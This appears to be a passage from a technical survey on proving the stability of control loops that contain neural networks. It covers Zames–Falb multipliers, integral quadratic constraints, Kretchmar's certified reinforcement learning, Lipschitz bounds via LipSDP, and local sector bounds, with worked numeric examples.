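Σ (x(t) − Σ h_s x(t − s)) φ(x(t)) ≥ 0.

The expression in brackets is the signal after it passes through the filter F = 1 − H, where the weights h_s are the impulse response of H. If φ is odd (φ(−x) = −φ(x)), as tanh is, the weights may have either sign as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1. Replacing x with x − φ(x)/k also makes use of an upper limit k on the slope of φ and gives the entry in the table.

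The constraint excludes the false proofs that a constant gain allowed. The network of four ReLU neurons in the previous section made the loop x(t+1) = φ(x(t)) − 0.8x(t−1) cycle through 1, 2, −1, −2. Over one cycle, the products x(t)φ(x(t)) add up to 0, but the products x(t+1)φ(x(t)) add up to 2. The second sum cannot exceed the first if φ never decreases, but this network's φ decreases between 1 and 2.

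Suppose instead that φ in this loop has a slope between 0 and k. The circle criterion proves stability only for k below 0.40. A Zames–Falb filter with a single weight, F = 1 − he^(iω) with h just below 1, proves it for k below 1.17. When φ is a constant gain, the loop is stable for gains up to 1.8. Adding more weights to the search may raise the 1.17 limit but cannot lower it.

This filter is non-causal because it uses x(t+1) at time t. No controller could do that, but the filter is only part of the proof and does not have to be built. The older theory justified non-causal multipliers by factoring them into causal and anticausal parts, which is awkward when there are several signals. The 1997 theorem allows them without special treatment, provided that the loop is well-posed for every τ.

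Megretski and Rantzer illustrate the benefit with an actuator that saturates at magnitude 1. The plant is s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1), and the controller multiplies its output by −k. The circle criterion guarantees stability for k below 8.12, Popov's criterion for k below 8.90, and the Zames–Falb filter s/(s + 1) for every positive k. They then add an unknown delay. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability for any delay, but only for k below 1.37. They combine the multiplier for the saturation with one for the delay to compute a limit on k for each bound on the delay.

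In 1957 Rudolf Kalman conjectured that if a loop is stable for every constant gain within the slope limits, it is also stable for every function whose slope stays within them, which would make all of this unnecessary. Carrasco and colleagues report that the conjecture is true for continuous-time loops with up to three state variables, which includes the plant above, but false in general. One of O'Shea's examples, with four state variables, is stable for every positive constant gain, but it appeared to be unstable when Carrasco and colleagues simulated it with a saturation and a gain of 2000.

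The multipliers were little used for about twenty years, because engineers in the 1960s preferred tests that they could draw on paper, and choosing a filter from such a large family needs a computer. The search is still awkward because Condition 3 restricts the filter's frequency response, the limit on the weights restricts its response in time, and both must hold at once. Some methods fix the filter's poles in advance, and others accept a cautious bound on the sum of the weights. In discrete time the filter can be a finite list of weights, as in the example above. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) searches over both such lists and filters with an infinitely long response, and claims the best results then published for discrete-time loops with slope-restricted functions. Turner adds that nobody yet knows whether every loop that is stable for all functions with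 a given slope limit has a Zames–Falb proof, though results so far suggest that this is close to true.

The same constraints apply outside control. Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly stepping against its slope. It is a simple linear system in feedback with the function's gradient, and the gradient of a convex function of one variable never decreases. In *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014) used this property to compute upper bounds on the convergence rates of such algorithms.

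### From frequencies to a matrix inequality

Condition 3 has to hold at infinitely many frequencies, and a grid can miss a narrow peak, as happened in μ-analysis. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma avoids the grid. It grew out of the discovery in the 1960s that Popov's frequency tests and Lyapunov's method were proving the same results. For a system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t), v(t) = Cx(t) and a constant multiplier Π, the lemma states that condition 3 holds at every frequency exactly when some symmetric matrix P satisfies

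[[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB], [BᵀPA, BᵀPB]] + [[C, 0], [0, I]]ᵀ Π [[C, 0], [0, I]] < 0.

This is a single LMI. The first matrix gives the change in V(x) = xᵀPx over one time step, so V, with P unknown, serves as a Lyapunov function. If Π varies with frequency, one adds the states of the filter Ψ to x and replaces Π with J.

The tank shows how the LMI works. With w for the neuron's output, the loop is

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − w(t), 2w(kx − w) ≥ 0.

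Take V = x², so that P = 1. Over one step V changes by

(0.5x − w)² − x² = −0.75x² − xw + w².

If w could be anything, this could be positive, for example when x = 0 and w = 1. But the neuron's output is 0 when x is 0. The S-procedure brings in this knowledge by adding the constraint, multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0, and requiring the total to be negative for every x and w other than zero:

−0.75x² − xw + w² + λ·2w(kx − w) < 0.

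For any pair that the neuron can produce, the added term is zero or positive, so the change in V must be negative. For impossible pairs such as x = 0 and w = 1, the change in V may be positive, because the added term outweighs it. The matrix of the whole expression is

| | x | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.75 | λk − 0.5 |
| w | λk − 0.5 | 1 − 2λ |

With k = 1.4 and λ = 0.9, the diagonal entries are −0.75 and −0.8 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.76. The determinant is 0.6 − 0.5776 = 0.0224. A two-by-two symmetric matrix with negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant is negative definite, so the loop is stable for k = 1.4. Any λ from 0.55 to 0.93 works. This range narrows as k rises and disappears at k = 1.5, as a short calculation with the determinant shows. The frequency test gave the same limit, as the lemma implies.

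Several constraints each get a weight of their own. Let the tank's coefficient drift anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so that

x(t+1) = 0.5x + p − w, 0.04x² − p² ≥ 0, 2w(kx − w) ≥ 0.

For k = 1.2, weights of 4.6 on the first constraint and 0.76 on the second make the three-by-three matrix negative definite. The search succeeds for every positive k below 1.3, which is the true limit, since 0.3 − 1.3 = −1. The μ test, which did not use the neuron's sign, succeeded only up to k = 0.3.

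In these examples one can find the weights by hand. For larger systems a semidefinite program finds P and all the weights together, since both enter linearly. Separating the system into components also reduces the computation. Suppose a system has 20 states and five gains that each vary with time between two limits. A direct search for a common Lyapunov function must satisfy one 20-by-20 inequality for each of the 32 combinations of extreme gains, or 640 rows in total. Megretski and Rantzer prove that an IQC test with constant multipliers is equivalent, and by their formula it has 185 rows. Software can also help set up the test. LTH's *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), a lecture course at Lund, covers an IQC toolbox along with the theory. Hu, Lacerda and Seiler, in *Robustness Analysis of Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems with Dissipation Inequalities*, note that an existing MATLAB function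 performs the main step in splitting a multiplier into a filter and a constant matrix.

### Hard and soft constraints

The tank calculation is also an example of dissipativity, an older idea from Jan Willems. A system is dissipative if it has a stored quantity V, never negative, that cannot rise by more than a "supply" computed from the system's input and output. In a circuit, V is the stored energy and the supply is the electrical power. In the tank, the linear part is dissipative with the supply −λ·2w(kx − w), and the neuron keeps that supply at or below zero, so V has to fall. *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* (2014) describes IQCs as a generalisation of dissipativity that captures frequency-dependent properties. The two descriptions coincide when there is no filter.

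With a filter, there is a complication. An argument about stored energy adds up the supply from the start to some finite time T, so it needs

Σ z(t)ᵀ J z(t) ≥ 0, summed up to T, for every T.

An IQC with this property is called hard, and one whose sum must be non-negative only over all time is called soft. The sector bound is hard because every term is non-negative. The Zames–Falb constraint with a look-ahead of one step, in which each term is (x(t) − x(t+1))φ(x(t)), is soft. For example, if φ is tanh and x takes the values 1, 3 and then 0 forever, the first term is −1.52 and the second is 2.99. The total over all time is positive, as the constraint requires, but the sum after one step is negative, so an energy argument that stopped there would fail.

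When G is linear, the 1997 theorem accepts soft constraints and does not require V to be positive, because its proof varies τ instead of moving forwards in time. But condition 3 uses a frequency response, so the theorem in this form does not apply if the known part of the loop is nonlinear or changes with time. An energy argument does apply in those cases, which gave researchers a reason to connect the two approaches.

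Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, started from the fact that the same Π can be split into a filter and a constant matrix in many ways. Some of these factorisations give a hard constraint and others a soft one, so hardness is a property of the factorisation, not the multiplier. Seiler, in *Stability Analysis with Dissipation Inequalities and Integral Quadratic Constraints*, then showed that if the upper-left block of Π is positive and the lower-right block is negative at every frequency, there is a factorisation in which Ψ and its inverse are both stable and J is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. This factorisation makes the constraint hard, and every solution P of the LMI gives a nonnegative V. The energy argument then proves everything that the frequency test proves. The classical passivity multipliers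 meet the sign conditions on Π after small adjustments.

*Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) also translates both the constraint on Δ and the frequency condition on G into inequalities in time. In *Connections between integral quadratic constraints and dissipativity*, Khong and Lanzon compare the approaches more broadly and show that hard IQC theory can reproduce a recent dissipativity method for systems that may be unstable without feedback.

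Hu and colleagues extended the results to discrete time. They show how to drop the requirement that V be non-negative, which can make the test stricter than necessary when the factorisation is not Seiler's. Their version also deals directly with a loop that starts away from its equilibrium, giving a constant c such that the size of the state never exceeds c times its starting size, whatever that size was. The uncertain component must start from a fixed internal state. This is a real restriction if the component contains a motor or a filter, but it does not affect a feedforward network, which has no internal state.

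## 1990 to 2007: neural networks in the loop and their first certificates

While control theorists were developing integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), other researchers had begun putting neural networks into control loops, mostly without stability proofs. In *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990) used simulations to argue that networks could both model and control nonlinear plants.

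Linear design methods were mature by then, but they produce only linear controllers. *Neural Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (1995) points out that even when engineers know a nonlinear plant's equations exactly, they have no general way to choose a controller that stabilises it and makes it follow a target. A network with enough neurons can approximate almost any control law, so researchers hoped that training would find a suitable one.

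Supervised learning was hard to apply to controllers because it trains a network to reproduce correct outputs, and nobody knows the correct control action in advance. *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) surveys the ways around this. Some researchers trained a network to imitate an existing controller, such as a human operator. Others trained it to invert the plant, so that it could calculate the action that produces a desired output. Inversion fails if two different actions give the same output, and small errors in the inverse can change the action a great deal. A third method was to train one network to model the plant, use its derivatives to calculate how a different action would have reduced the output error, and train a second network, the controller, on the result. Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct actions, only a score such as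 the size of the tracking error.

Early stability results for these controllers were narrow. Levin and Narendra's *Control of nonlinear dynamical systems using neural networks* (1993) studied how to stabilise a plant around an equilibrium when the controller can measure the whole state. Kretchmar objected that their guarantee holds only near the equilibrium, in a region that may be arbitrarily small. Other researchers used Lyapunov functions to prove that a particular learning rule makes the control error shrink. Hayakawa, Haddad and Hovakimyan later developed this approach further in *A New Characterization of Stable Neural Network Control for Discrete-Time Uncertain Systems*. Kretchmar complained that the early proofs of this kind ignored the difference between the physical plant and its model. He wrote that neural controllers remained largely confined to academic experiments because most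 industrial users required a guarantee of stability.

### The case for a certificate

Training improves a controller's average performance over the training conditions. It does not penalise a loop for being close to instability, and Doyle's LQG example had shown how close an optimal controller can come. Adding random perturbations during training, as Venkataraman and Seiler did, makes a fragile controller less likely, but the designer still has to check how robust the result is.

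Simulation can miss a failing case, as the tank with an uncertain coefficient showed. A finite set of runs can rule out failure only if the engineer also knows how much the behaviour can change between one tested plant and the next. This is realistic for one uncertain parameter, but ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations. If the uncertainty may be any stable linear system below a given size, no finite list of parameters can describe it.

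A controller that keeps learning after installation raises a further problem, because a test of its current weights may not apply once they change. The controller can also fail while it learns by trial and error. Kretchmar remarks that a learner could crash thousands of helicopters before it found a stable control law. Checking each new set of weights separately is not enough either. In the two-step loop from the 1960s section, the gain θ could stay at +1 or at −1 without harm, but the state grew when θ alternated between them. If θ is a weight and a learning rule switches it in this way, the loop fails even though every set of weights passes the check. Kretchmar therefore distinguishes static stability, which holds for fixed weights, from dynamic stability, which holds while the weights change. Freezing the weights after training removes this problem, but the controller can then no longer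 adapt to the real plant.

Robust control theory can deal with such networks because the sector and slope bounds on tanh hold for any weights. The neurons can therefore form the diagonal block Δ, and the network's linear maps become part of the plant. This step is sound but loses precision, because the block allows each neuron to be a different function within the sector, while the real neurons all apply the same tanh. Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, later used constraints for repeated nonlinearities to recover some of that precision.

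One objection to this approach was that it was too conservative. A robust controller already gives up performance to protect against plants that may not exist, and a further allowance for the network could leave it no room to improve performance. Kretchmar responded by keeping a fixed robust controller and adding the network's output to it. The fixed controller performs reasonably from the start, the network then recovers some of the lost performance on the actual plant, and the operator can switch the network off if it causes problems. How much the network can improve performance still depends on the plant.

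The need for a model is a harder objection to answer. Reinforcement learning appealed to engineers because it required little knowledge of the plant, while a certificate requires a linear model and a bound on its error. An engineer who has already designed a robust controller for the plant has both, so the certificate requires little extra information. But this doesn't help with plants that are too complicated to model, and controlling such plants was one of the main reasons for trying neural networks.

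### Small gain and NLq theory

Kretchmar describes an early use of the small-gain theorem by Bass and Lee in 1994. They fitted a linear model to a nonlinear plant and trained a network to model the difference between the two rather than control the plant. They then bounded the size of the network's output and treated the network as an uncertainty block. This let them design an ordinary robust controller for the linear model and prove stability with a variant of the small-gain theorem.

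A group in Leuven developed a more general theory for loops made of networks. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, studied recurrent networks, whose outputs return as inputs at the next step. They wrote such a network as an alternating sequence of linear maps and nonlinear functions that satisfy a sector condition, and called the result an NLq system, where q is the number of layers. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996), in *NL q Theory*, used the same form to describe whole control loops that join a network model of the plant to a network controller.

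With two layers and no outside input, the state of such a system obeys

x(t+1) = Γ₁W₁Γ₂W₂x(t),

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Each Γ is a diagonal matrix that holds the ratios tanh(z)/z of one layer's neurons. The ratios change with the state, but they always lie between 0 and 1, so neither Γ can lengthen a vector. Suppose that two positive diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ satisfy

‖D₁W₁D₂⁻¹‖ · ‖D₂W₂D₁⁻¹‖ < 1,

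where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. Diagonal matrices can change places in a product, so each D can move past the Γ beside it, and the length of D₁x must then shrink at every step. This is the D-scaling of μ-analysis with constant scalings, which remain valid for nonlinear parts. Diagonal scaling is one of three types of stability criterion that Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, list for these systems.

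A network with one layer of two neurons shows the effect:

x₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5x₁(t) + x₂(t)), x₂(t+1) = tanh(0.5x₂(t)).

The network's weight matrix has a largest singular value of 1.21, which is above the limit of 1, so the test fails without scaling. Scaling with D = diag(1, 2) reduces the off-diagonal weight from 1 to 0.5 and the largest singular value to 0.81. This proves that the network returns to zero from every starting state.

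The Leuven group also used these conditions as constraints during training. In *Application of NLq Neural Control Theory to a Ball and Beam System*, Verrelst, Van Acker and colleagues (1998) studied a standard laboratory problem in which a controller tilts a beam to move a ball along it. They fitted a neural network model to the system, trained a controller by backpropagation subject to NLq stability conditions, and tested it in simulation and on a real ball and beam. The controller was linear, so the neural network in this proof was the model of the plant. Kretchmar considered the Leuven work the leading effort in the field, but noted that its training method guaranteed only static stability. Each set of weights reached during training gave a stable loop, but the proof did not cover the changes between them.

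### Learning inside a certified range of weights

Kretchmar addressed those changes at Colorado State University. His advisers included Charles Anderson, who worked on reinforcement learning; Peter Young, who had helped extend μ-analysis to real parameters; and Douglas Hittle, who specialized in heating systems. *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) presented the work in a control journal.

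In their scheme, the fixed controller and the network both receive the tracking error e, which is the target minus the plant's output, and the plant receives the sum of their actions. The network has one hidden layer, with input weights W and output weights V, and Kretchmar writes its output as

û = VΓWe,

where Γ again holds the ratios tanh(z)/z. He replaces each ratio by 0.5 + 0.5δ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. This is the same shift to the middle of the sector that raised the tank's provable limit from 0.5 to 1.5.

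Learning adds a second kind of uncertainty because the weights change. Kretchmar gives each weight Wᵢ a range from Wᵢ(1 − bᵢ) to Wᵢ(1 + bᵢ) and uses a separate δ to represent its position in that range. A network with three inputs, ten neurons and one output has 40 weights, so the analysis has to handle 50 uncertain quantities, one for each weight and neuron, in addition to any in the plant.

1. Check that the loop is stable with the fixed controller alone.
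2. Add the network, with small output weights, and check that the loop is stable while the weights stay constant.
3. Choose a trial range for every weight and test the loop. If it passes, enlarge all the ranges by the same factor. If it fails, shrink them. Repeat until the loop only just passes.
4. Train the network, applying each update as long as every weight stays within its range.
5. When an update would take a weight outside its range, keep the last permitted weights and go back to step 3 with new ranges around them.

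Step 4 can use any learning rule that respects the ranges and, in the IQC version, changes the weights no faster than a stated rate. The group used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and a second component (the critic) learns to predict future rewards.

The tank is simple enough to follow the procedure by hand. Give it the fixed controller −0.3x, so that x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + û(t), and let the network be û = v tanh(wx). Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.2 plus some fraction of vw, so the loop is stable whenever vw lies between −1.2 and 0.8. Start with w = 1 and v = −0.1, and allow both weights the same percentage change b. The most negative product in the range is −0.1(1 + b)², so b can be just under 246 per cent. Now suppose that learning leaves w at 1 and keeps pushing v downwards:

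| Round | v at the start | Permitted change in each weight | v at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 246% | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 86% | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.64 | 36% | −0.88 |
| 4 | −0.88 | 17% | −1.03 |
| 5 | −1.03 | 8% | −1.11 |
| 6 | −1.11 | 4% | −1.15 |

The ranges shrink as v approaches the limit of −1.2, so the learner needs a new analysis for each smaller piece of progress.

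In this loop, V(x) = x² falls at every step in every round, even while the weights change. A larger loop may need a different proof for each set of ranges. If the learner eventually stays within one set, that set's proof guarantees the loop settles. Kretchmar's theorem does not cover a learner that moves to new ranges forever, because the state can grow briefly after each move.

Kretchmar described his method as the first to guarantee stability while a neural controller learns. That claim needs qualifying, because his survey includes a 1992 Lyapunov proof by Sanner and Slotine for an adaptive network. Unlike theirs, his method covers errors in the plant model and leaves the choice of learning rule open.

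The group ran the tests with both μ and IQC software, but only the IQC results count as proofs. The μ program in Matlab let the scalings vary with frequency, which is valid only for linear, time-invariant uncertainty. Kretchmar acknowledged that a loop could pass this test and still be unstable, though he found it a good indicator for his own systems. For the IQC test, the group combined a Zames–Falb multiplier for tanh with a multiplier for slowly changing weights. The IQC software was an unsupported trial version from MIT and took longer to run.

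### The distillation column and the heating system

Kretchmar tried the method on four tasks: a simple positioning system, a mass on a damped spring, a simulated distillation column, and a model of a heating coil. He chose the first two because readers could work out the best control law themselves. He did not intend any of the four as a comparison with other control methods.

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and adjusting one of its controls disturbs more than one output. Anderson, Young and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, first show a decoupling controller, which is designed to cancel this interaction. It works well on the nominal model and very badly on a perturbed plant. A robust controller responds less aggressively on the nominal model but much better on the perturbed plant. They then added the learning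 network to the robust controller and measured the error on the perturbed plant:

| Controller | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.646 |
| Robust | 0.286 |
| Robust with learning | 0.243 |

Replacing the nominal controller with the robust one reduced error by 56 per cent, and learning then reduced the robust controller's error by 15 per cent, so most of the improvement came from conventional robust design. Without the IQC limits on its weights, the learner reached equally good final performance but made the loop unstable for periods during learning. In this simulation, the certificate therefore made learning safer without reducing final performance. Anderson and colleagues give a single figure for each controller, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

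The method was intended for heating and ventilation systems, which are nonlinear and change over time. Their temperatures and air flows affect one another, yet conventional installations control each quantity with a separate simple loop. The group had earlier found that a learning network could improve control of such a system, but had no guarantee of stability. Kretchmar concluded from his case study with the heating-coil model that heating systems were good candidates for the method, but that applying it badly could limit its benefit.

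Anderson and colleagues also built a laboratory system in which an electric boiler supplied hot water through a three-way valve to a coil, which warmed air from a blower and a mixing box. A computer controlled the temperature and flow of the air leaving the system, along with the mixed-air and water temperatures. The group designed several robust controllers that coordinated these quantities, used a conventional controller as the baseline, and ran at least one of the robust designs on the hardware. They listed certified learning on the model and the real system as work in progress, so the controllers tested on hardware did not learn, and the column's error figures come from simulation.

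### The cost of repeated proofs

In later work at Colorado State, Anderson, Young and colleagues applied the IQC approach to recurrent networks in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007). A feedforward network can react only to its current inputs, which may not reveal the plant's full state, but a recurrent network can learn to estimate the unmeasured parts.

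Knight, another doctoral student in the group, examined why the method needed so much computation. He took a mass on a spring under a conventional controller and added a network with one neuron and two adjustable weights. He varied each weight from −4 to 4, mapped the combinations he could prove stable, and measured the average tracking error within that region. Some stable settings reduced the error, and the best lay well away from the region's edge. But the ranges in which the weights could safely change were smallest near the edge, as in the tank example. Knight reported that learning often drove the weights there, and the procedure then needed more and more stability tests. He concluded that the testing limited a naive version of the method to extremely simple systems.

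Knight's remedy used the upper bound on the loop's gain that the stability test provides along with its pass-or-fail result. This bound rises steeply near the edge of the region where stability can be proved. Knight added a term to each weight update that pushes the weights away from that edge. This reduced the number of full stability tests but required solving many smaller problems. He demonstrated the method on a simulated system of connected masses with nonlinear friction. In 2008 he wrote that applications of reinforcement learning for online adaptation on real systems "remain elusive", and attributed this to the lack of guarantees of performance and safety.

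Wang still used this approach in a paper accepted in 2015. He used IQCs to cover a network's nonlinearity, its changing weights and the error in the plant model, and computed a range of parameters within which the loop stays stable.

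## 2018 to 2021: deep networks analysed as bounded nonlinearities

In the 2010s, deep reinforcement learning, which trains multilayer neural networks by trial and error, revived interest in neural network controllers. Its policy gradient methods estimate how a small change in each weight would alter the expected reward, then adjust all the weights at once. After such methods mastered the game of Go, researchers began to apply them to robots and power grids, where an unstable control loop can cause serious damage.

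The Colorado State procedure was too slow for these networks because it needs the value of every weight and a new stability test each time learning reaches the edge of a permitted range. Between 2018 and 2020, several papers instead replaced the network's nonlinear parts with simple bounds and used a semidefinite program to check every function within those bounds. Current work on certifying neural network controllers builds on these papers.

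### Bounds on the controller's slopes

In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) describe a controller only by its partial derivatives, which measure how fast each action changes as each measurement changes. The user sets a lower and an upper bound on each derivative. The certificate covers every controller whose derivatives stay within these bounds, so training can change the weights freely as long as it keeps the derivatives there.

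A cruder description is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If f(0) = 0, L is an upper bound on the controller's gain, so a proof that uses only L is a small-gain proof. Such a proof does not use the signs of the slopes or information about which measurements affect which actions. For the tank, using the slope's sign as well as its size raised the provable limit on k from 0.5 to 1.5.

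For a controller with several measurements and actions, Jin and Lavaei change one measurement at a time and write each action as

uᵢ = Σⱼ δᵢⱼxⱼ,

where each slope δᵢⱼ may vary with the state but stays between its two bounds. Each product δᵢⱼxⱼ then obeys a sector bound and has its own multiplier. If action i does not use measurement j, that product is zero. The stability test is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) that bounds the gain from exploration noise, the random changes a learner adds to its actions, to the plant's output. The number of multipliers depends on the number of measurements and actions, so adding neurons does not enlarge the test.

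Jin and Lavaei also prove that, for a linear plant, the test succeeds whenever the loop is robustly stable against all slopes that vary independently within their bounds. The test is therefore conservative because it allows this variation, whereas a real controller applies one fixed function. The plant must be stable without the network, so an unstable plant first needs a conventional stabilising controller.

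They tried the method on two simulated problems. In the first, several aircraft had to form a pattern, and each could measure only its distances from its neighbours. In the second, generators in a standard model of the New England power grid had to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. The largest Lipschitz constant that they could certify depended on how much the test used:

| Information used in the test | Flight formation | Power grid |
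|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also slopes that are mostly of one sign | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the other two. Jin and Lavaei monitored the slopes during training and, where a slope had kept the same sign, moved its opposite bound close to zero, with a margin of about 0.1. This does not prove that the slopes stay within the new bounds in states that training did not visit. The flight controllers did not need this information, because their Lipschitz constants stayed below 1.2 throughout training.

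To keep the controllers within the certified limit, training rescaled the weights whenever the Lipschitz constant became too large. Compared with the conventional controllers that had stabilised each system, the trained networks reduced the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 in the flight problem and from 50.8 to 23.9 in the power grid. Without the limit, the power grid controllers performed slightly better at first, but their performance began to fall after about 500 iterations. They eventually destabilised the grid as their Lipschitz constants kept growing.

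### Constraints for every neuron

The slope bounds describe only the controller's overall input-output behaviour. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) instead describes each neuron by quadratic inequalities relating its input v to its output w. Any property that follows from these inequalities also holds for the network. The paper applies this method to a single pass through a network, with no plant or feedback, to check whether every input in a given set produces a safe output.

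The sector and slope bounds from robust control supply some of the inequalities. Another uses the limits on a neuron's output. For tanh, it is

(w + 1)(1 − w) ≥ 0.

This expression contains a constant, so Fazlyab and his co-authors add a 1 to the list of signals to keep it in matrix form. They also use the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. If one tanh neuron has a larger input than another, its output is also larger, but by no more than the difference in their inputs. A network of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. For a ReLU, three conditions describe the function exactly:

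w(w − v) = 0, w ≥ 0, w ≥ v.

The S-procedure, used earlier for the tank, combines these facts into one LMI. The LMI contains the sum of three matrices, which describe the set of inputs, the neurons and the safety requirement, and a solver searches for multipliers that make this sum negative semidefinite. If such multipliers exist, every input in the set gives a safe output. The network may still be safe if the search fails, because the inequalities also allow behaviour that the real neurons cannot produce.

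Limiting the inputs can make the inequalities more precise. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input is never negative passes it on unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues suggested using their constraints for feedback loops as well, and others soon did.

### Computing a Lipschitz constant

A certificate like Jin and Lavaei's is useful only if someone can show that the trained network stays within the limit it sets. Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*). For activations whose slopes never exceed 1, such as tanh and ReLU, the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values is a quick upper bound. This bound is often far too high, because the signals that one layer amplifies most may not be those that the next layer amplifies most.

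Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, computed a better bound with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and compare its outputs for two inputs that differ by d. The inputs to the neurons then differ by v = W₁d. Call the differences in the neurons' outputs w. If the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, then wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron. LipSDP searches for the smallest ρ, with a non-negative weight tᵢ for each neuron, such that

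‖W₂w‖² − ρ‖d‖² + Σ 2tᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0 for all d and w.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so ‖W₂w‖² is at most ρ‖d‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

A network with two neurons shows the improvement:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

It returns x unchanged between −1 and 1, and limits larger values to −1 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2. In LipSDP, setting t₁ = t₂ = 1 and ρ = 1 turns the left-hand side into

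−(d − w₁ − w₂)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives the exact value of 1. If this network controls the tank through u = −kf(x), the small-gain theorem now proves stability for k below 0.5, whereas the product bound allows only k below 0.25.

LipSDP has versions with one weight per neuron and one weight per layer. A third version added constraints between pairs of neurons, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this version is wrong. The pair constraint holds for two neurons in the same pass through the network, but LipSDP compares changes between two passes. In the paper's counterexample, the input to one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and its output stays at 0, while the input to another rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The first ReLU's input rises more than the second's but its output rises less, which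 the pair constraint does not allow.

Pauli and colleagues also gave a two-neuron tanh network with a Lipschitz constant close to 1, for which the faulty version accepts any positive bound. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that this version's results almost matched a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. That agreement is no longer evidence of accuracy, because a method that can underestimate the constant could produce it. The other two versions remain valid, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one weight per neuron to avoid this problem.

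With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They handled a network of 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds. Splitting can loosen the bound, for the same reason that the product bound is loose. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time bound, but reports that it has severe difficulties with deep and wide networks.

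### Why some proofs must be local

Lipschitz bounds cannot prove that a network stabilises an unstable plant, because a controller that always outputs zero also satisfies them. The sector [0, 1] has the same problem because it allows every neuron to output zero, which would leave the plant without feedback.

A sector with a lower slope above zero would exclude this case, but no such sector contains tanh for all inputs. As v grows, tanh(v) stays below 1, so tanh(v)/v approaches zero. A bounded controller has a real limitation here, which no better description can remove. Consider the plant

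x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), with a > 1 and |u(t)| ≤ M.

If |x(t)| is greater than M/(a − 1), then

|x(t+1)| ≥ a|x(t)| − M > |x(t)|.

The state is still beyond M/(a − 1) after this step, so it keeps growing whatever the controller does. The same argument applies to any linear plant with a mode that grows exponentially, if x stands for the part of the state along that mode. A tanh network always has a bounded output, and even if a ReLU network's output is unbounded, the motor or valve that carries out its commands has a limit. For a plant with a growing mode, one can therefore prove only that the loop returns to its equilibrium from some starting states. The full set of these states is the region of attraction.

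Suppose that a chemical reaction heats the tank, so that without control each deviation grows by 20 per cent per step:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)).

With M = 1, no controller can recover from a deviation above 5. This one can recover from deviations very close to that limit. A deviation of 4.9 shrinks to 4.88 in one step and eventually disappears, but a deviation of 5.1 grows.

### Sector bounds on an interval

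Yin and colleagues proved stability in such cases with local sector bounds, which need to hold only on a chosen interval. If v lies between −v̄ and v̄, tanh(v) lies in the sector from tanh(v̄)/v̄ to 1. In the heated tank, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 minus a number in that sector:

| Interval limit v̄ | Lower slope of the sector | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.276 |
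| 1 | 0.762 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.718 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.200 | just above 1 |

The proof works for any interval limit up to just below 5, so in this example it covers almost the whole region of attraction. The state cannot leave the interval because every deviation inside it shrinks.

For an interval limit of 2, the S-procedure gives the same result with V(x) = 0.25x². Let w be the neuron's output, and add 0.4(w − 0.482x)(x − w) to the change in V over one step. The total is

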